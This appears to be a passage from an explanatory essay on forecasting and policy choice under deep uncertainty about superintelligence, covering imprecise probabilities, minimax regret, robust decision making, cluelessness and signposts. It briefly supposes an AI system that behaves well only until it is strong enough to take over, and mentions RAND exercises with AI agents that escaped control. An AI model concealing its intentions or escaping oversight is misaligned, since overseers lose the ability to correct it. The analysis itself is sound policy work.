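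If lock-in happened, some forecasts over a million years could be more reliable than today's forecasts over ten, but only those about features that the institution held fixed. Someone who knew that a constitution would last could not predict from that what music people would write under it.

The combined risk from everything that might end a lock-in would have to be tiny. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it could be no more than about 1 in 10 million a year. Several things could push the risk above that:

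- **Rivals.** An institution that controls most of the world's power may still face a group that it has failed to notice, or a split among its own AI systems. If two factions of similar strength emerged, each would find the other hard to predict.
- **Drift in goals.** Repairing copies works only when they fail independently. If every copy misinterprets an instruction in the same way, the majority vote confirms the mistake. A change in scientific theory could cause this, as with the system that wants diamonds and then learns that its idea of an atom was wrong.
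- **Unforeseen discoveries.** A new weapon could defeat the institution's defences, and Popper's argument suggests that it could not know in advance what the weapon would be. It could ban research to protect itself, but the ban would also stop it from discovering dangers that already existed.
- **Outside shocks.** A sufficiently advanced civilisation could probably survive an asteroid or a supervolcano, particularly if it had spread beyond Earth. A meeting with an equally advanced alien civilisation would be harder to plan for, and nobody knows how likely it is.

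## Forecasting and deciding when the outcomes cannot be listed

Governments and companies have to make decisions about superintelligence before anyone can list everything it might lead to. People disagree about whether to state probabilities in this situation. Supporters say that even a rough number lets others correct a forecaster's reasoning. Two advisers may agree that rapid progress "could well happen" when one means 20% and the other 70%. If they give numbers, they will notice the disagreement and can ask each other for reasons, and someone can later score their forecasts.

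Opponents, following Frank Knight, think that such numbers give a false impression of knowledge. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King renewed this argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), using the hunt for Osama bin Laden as one example. In 2011 advisers gave President Obama probabilities ranging from below 50% to 95% that bin Laden was living in a certain house in Pakistan. Obama later complained that the probabilities disguised the uncertainty. Kay and King would rather have people ask "What is going on here?" and choose a plan that would still work if their answer is wrong.

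The story partly supports both sides. One adviser's 95%, taken alone, would have suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. But the spread of answers showed Obama how differently people read the same evidence, which he could not have seen if they had all said "probably".

A better reason for distrust is that the truth may be missing from the forecaster's list. Suppose someone thinks that a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and considers both equally likely. After ten heads in a row, Bayes' theorem makes her 86% sure that it is the 60% coin. If the coin has two heads, more tosses will make her surer of the wrong answer. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety suspects that AI forecasting has this problem, because even people who had long studied AI's future failed to predict the rise of language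 models. The same forecaster thinks it would be a mistake to replace probabilities with scenario planning, which might provide no way to notice that all the hypotheses are bad. The woman with the coin could notice this after fifty heads in a row, because both of her hypotheses make that result extremely unlikely.

It also matters what people mean when they say that something cannot be forecast. Heninger's claim that nobody could predict a pinball for 12 bounces is specific, and readers can check the calculation. Someone who wants stronger evidence before expecting a catastrophe sets a standard of proof that others can try to meet. But someone who says that AI has too many possibilities for anyone to forecast gives others nothing to check. Taken literally, that claim is also false, since forecasters did fairly well at predicting most of the 2025 benchmark scores that Epoch AI examined.

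### A range instead of a number

Someone who cannot defend a single probability can give a range, called an imprecise probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people seem to think this way. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability fits both preferences, because red and black cannot both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn. A range of 30% to 70% for each color fits, if people judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning.

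Now suppose a government must prepare for a transition to superintelligence that could be fast or slow, and thinks the chance of a fast one is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. It has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Pays if fast | Pays if slow | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a fast transition | 100 | 0 | 20 to 80 | 100 |
| Bet on a slow transition | 0 | 100 | 20 to 80 | 100 |
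| Stay flexible | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any policy could have achieved there. A government that bets on a fast transition and gets a slow one scores 0 when it could have scored 100, so its regret is 100. The flexible policy's regret is always 30. The statistician Leonard Savage's "minimax regret" rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the flexible one.

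Someone who assigns a single probability *p* to a fast transition could still do better by betting. Betting on a fast transition is worth 100*p* points on average, which is more than the 70 from staying flexible whenever *p* is above 0.7. Betting on a slow transition is best when *p* is below 0.3. Someone who is confident that the chance of a fast transition is 0.75 would therefore give up 5 points on average by staying flexible.

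The result also depends on the payoffs. If the flexible policy paid 85, it would beat both bets at every probability in the range. If it paid only 40, its largest regret would be 60, still the smallest of the three, but it would not be the best policy at any probability, because one of the bets is always worth at least 50. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets would be better, since that is worth 50 on average whatever the chance of a fast transition. So choosing a policy only by its largest regret can favor flexibility even when it pays too little.

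Climate economists face similar choices. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) explains that choosing the policy with the best worst case is often too conservative, and that no method gives policymakers a unique answer. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each climate model, but uses minimax regret to choose between policies when experts disagree about which model is right.

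### Testing a policy against thousands of futures

Real decisions involve far more than two futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, described a method called robust decision making, which looks for policies that do reasonably well in many futures instead of the best policy for one forecast. (This Popper is Steven, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, not Karl.) They designed it for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely things are, or which outcomes are better. They demonstrated it on the problem of how the world could grow richer without ruining the environment:

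1. They listed possible policies, the main uncertainties, and four ways of judging the results.
2. They used a simple computer model to generate many futures, with different rates of economic growth, costs of cutting pollution, and so on.
3. They chose a promising policy, which held pollution per unit of economic output steady after 2010. A computer then searched for futures in which its regret was high. It did worst in a future where cleaner growth in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the policy ruined their economies.
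4. They changed the policy so that governments would relax the target if it cost more than 1% of national income. The computer searched again and found a future in which pollution grew unchecked and caused waves of epidemics.
5. They worked out how likely the bad futures would have to be before another policy was better.

Finally, they tested the revised policy in 2,278 futures and found high regret in 51. They calculated that decision-makers should abandon the policy only if they thought each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%. Adding a sudden technological advance, as colleagues suggested, lowered the threshold from nearly ten times to about five.

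In this method, probabilities come at the end. People who would never agree on the probability of each future may still agree that the probability of the bad ones is well below 19%, which is enough to choose a policy. Lempert and his colleagues did not offer the result as advice, because their model was too simple.

### Are the probabilities only hidden?

Critics can reply that robust methods merely hide probabilities in the choice of scenarios. The 19% figure, for example, depends on assuming that the 51 bad futures are all as likely as one another, and that the same is true of the other futures. The team had also discarded more than half of the 5,000 futures it first generated because their populations in 2050 looked implausible, which gave those futures a probability of zero in the calculation.

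Lempert and colleagues argued that analysts should err on the side of including too many futures, because they can remove an implausible one later but may never notice a missing one. They also suggested repeating the calculation with different probabilities to see whether the conclusion changes.

Adding futures can also cause problems. Suppose an adviser to the government imagines a future in which rivals exploit the flexible policy, which then loses 200 while both bets pay 0. The flexible policy now has the largest regret, 200, however far-fetched this future is. Savage recognised that his rule could give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and that in a group it gives an opinion held by one person as much weight as an opinion held by everyone else.

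A probability helps here. Let *t* be the chance of the new future, and suppose fast and slow transitions are otherwise equally likely. The flexible policy and the bets are then worth the same when

70(1 − t) − 200t = 50(1 − t)

which gives t = 1/11, or about 9%. The government does not need to know *t* exactly. It only has to judge whether *t* is above or below 9%, and it can stay flexible if it is below. So the critics are right that robust methods do not eliminate probabilities, but the methods can replace a long list of hard questions about them with a few easier ones.

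### When the unlisted outcomes may matter most

In these examples, the government knows what each policy would yield. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) considered what to do when the most important consequences are unknown. Helping someone across a road might delay a driver, change when he has a child, and so lead to the birth of a tyrant or a saint. Greaves thought people could ignore such effects, because they have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a saint. The decision is harder when people have reasons to expect both good and bad effects but cannot weigh them against each other, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. For example, preventing deaths from malaria changes how fast a population grows, which might help or harm people later.

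In 2021 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that people with imprecise probabilities might not be able to say that a charity that prevents malaria does more good overall than one that grants wishes to sick children. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, extends the problem to consequences nobody has thought of, which he calls unawareness. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another because of its total consequences for everyone, you need reason to expect that an ideal version of yourself, able to add them all up, would rate it higher.
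2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason.
3. Your understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions.

He concludes that nobody can justify preferring one action over another on this basis. People could still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni argues that unknown good and bad effects cannot be assumed to cancel out, because not knowing which are larger does not make them exactly equal. In an earlier essay, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argued that expected values should allow for outcomes people have not conceived of. Expected values then become wide ranges, and one policy can be better under some reasonable assumptions and worse under others. Suppose unlisted consequences could add anything from −1,000 to 1,000 to the value of each of the government's policies.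 A 20-point lead on the listed consequences would then be little reason to prefer a policy, unless the unlisted consequences were mostly the same for every policy.

Another objection is that people are unaware of many consequences in everyday life too, yet they are not clueless about whether to wear a seat belt. DiGiovanni replies that people understand such cases well and have a record of success in them, but have neither advantage with the far future. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay from August 2026, objects that it is unclear where to draw the line between the two. Wherever it is drawn, keeping a power grid running for the next ten years seems to belong with the everyday cases, while improving the next billion years may not. The argument for cluelessness is therefore a serious challenge to people who try to count every consequence for everyone, but a much smaller one to most policies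 on AI.

*The Train to Arbitraryland* was an entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The competition attracted 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The three judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, awarded smaller prizes but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had changed their minds significantly.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place by pointing out that even people with imprecise probabilities can rule out some actions. For example, they can rule out the flexible policy that pays 40, because tossing a coin between the bets is better at every probability. Thornley also proposed choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. One judge found this too weak, because the same action could look terrible under another set. Continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI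 company, for instance, might be best on some assumptions, but leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on others.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees. On a common rule, the government can prefer the flexible policy that pays 70 to a bet on a fast transition only if it is better at every probability in the range. It is not, because at 0.8 the bet is worth 80. Vinding suggested dividing the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths, which gives

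(70 − 50)/(0 + 30) = 0.67

in favour of the flexible policy. This seems closer to how people actually compare uncertain options. But a judge objected that the edges of the ranges are themselves hopelessly vague, so the formula may not settle hard cases.

### Signposts

A government that stays flexible needs to know when to stop. Lempert and colleagues describe planners who choose "signposts", events that would show they should change course. Short-range forecasting questions can serve as signposts, and people can score the forecasts within months.

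Suppose an event next year, such as an AI system completing a long research project without help, is four times as likely if the transition will be fast as if it will be slow. If the event happens, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of a fast transition by four. The government's range for the probability of a fast transition rises from 0.2–0.8 to 0.5–0.94. A second, independent sign that is equally strong raises it to 0.8–0.98. Betting on a fast transition is then worth at least 80, compared with 70 for staying flexible, so the government should switch if it still can. People who started with very different probabilities would now choose the same policy.

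Many published forecasting questions about AI are less useful than they could be. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a Metaculus tournament that asked how many research papers on language processing would appear by 2030. The answer would not clearly change anyone's plans. Asking whether a particular line of safety research will succeed would be more useful.

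Signposts also fail when rival theories predict the same events. Suppose one person thinks an AI system is safe, and another thinks it will behave well only until it is strong enough to take over. If both expect good behaviour next year, seeing it won't help decide who is right. One alternative is to ask forecasters now what a better-informed group will predict when it is asked in a year. Researchers can score the answers as soon as the group responds, but the scores measure agreement with the group, which may be wrong.

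Signposts show which future is coming, but planners also need to know whether a policy would improve it. Conditional forecasts estimate what would happen if the policy were adopted, but AI systems did poorly at this kind of forecasting when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them.

### Detailed scenarios

People often find a detailed story about the future more convincing than a simple one, although added details cannot make it more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this even among professional forecasters. In 1982, they asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations, and another how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. A story made of likely parts can still be unlikely as a whole, as with Carlsmith's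 six premises.

A scenario can still help planners even if it is unlikely. *AI 2027*, for example, described faster progress than has happened so far, but a company could use it to check whether its security would hold if AI systems took over much of its research. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, credits an earlier scenario, published by Daniel Kokotajlo in 2021, as a source of indicators that it now tracks across all its own scenarios, such as the supply of computing power.

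A larger set of scenarios has a better chance of including something close to what happens. Lempert and colleagues recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate electrically, and another expected a three-hour working day. Nobody in 1893 could have known which prediction to believe, but a plan that worked under both would not have required choosing between them. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using computers to generate thousands of scenarios, then designing AI policies that can adapt to almost any of them. But a computer can only combine the elements people give it, so an idea that nobody has had could still be missing from every scenario.

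### Keeping options open

When people expect to learn more, they have a reason to avoid irreversible decisions. But waiting can also remove options. A government that does nothing for five years is in effect betting that the transition will be slow. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the means to act early, expand their measures when necessary, and respond quickly as conditions change. Governments would have to pay for these means before knowing whether they will need them.

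People could also leave some questions to better-informed successors. Future generations will know things that people today cannot list, and a superintelligence might know far more. Deferring to successors makes sense if they keep the evidence, reason well and care about the right things. But letting a superintelligence decide also gives it power, which people may be unable to take back if its goals turn out to be wrong. Under lock-in, their descendants could not take it back either.

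RAND has already used scenarios to prepare for AGI. Girven reports that his team ran 52 exercises based on nine crisis scenarios over about a year, ending in 2025, with policymakers, researchers and business leaders. The scenarios included economic disruption, cyberattacks and AI agents that had escaped control. The two-hour sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. Girven says the goal was to prepare for crises, not predict them. The team recorded where people hesitated and which powers or plans they lacked. The exercises show that officials can practise for AGI without agreeing on when it will arrive, but a decision that works in an exercise might not work in a real crisis.

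People can also prepare when they disagree about what they are preparing for. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a January meeting, including two members of Congress, broadly agreed that more capable AI could pose significant risks, even though its timing is uncertain and the concept of AGI is contested.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than try to win a race to advanced AI or slow progress towards it. As with the flexible policy in the example, the value of this strategy depends on how much the country would give up by not committing to racing or slowing down. The strategy is attractive if the loss is 30 points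 out of 100, but if it is 60, even choosing between the two bets by coin toss would be better on average.
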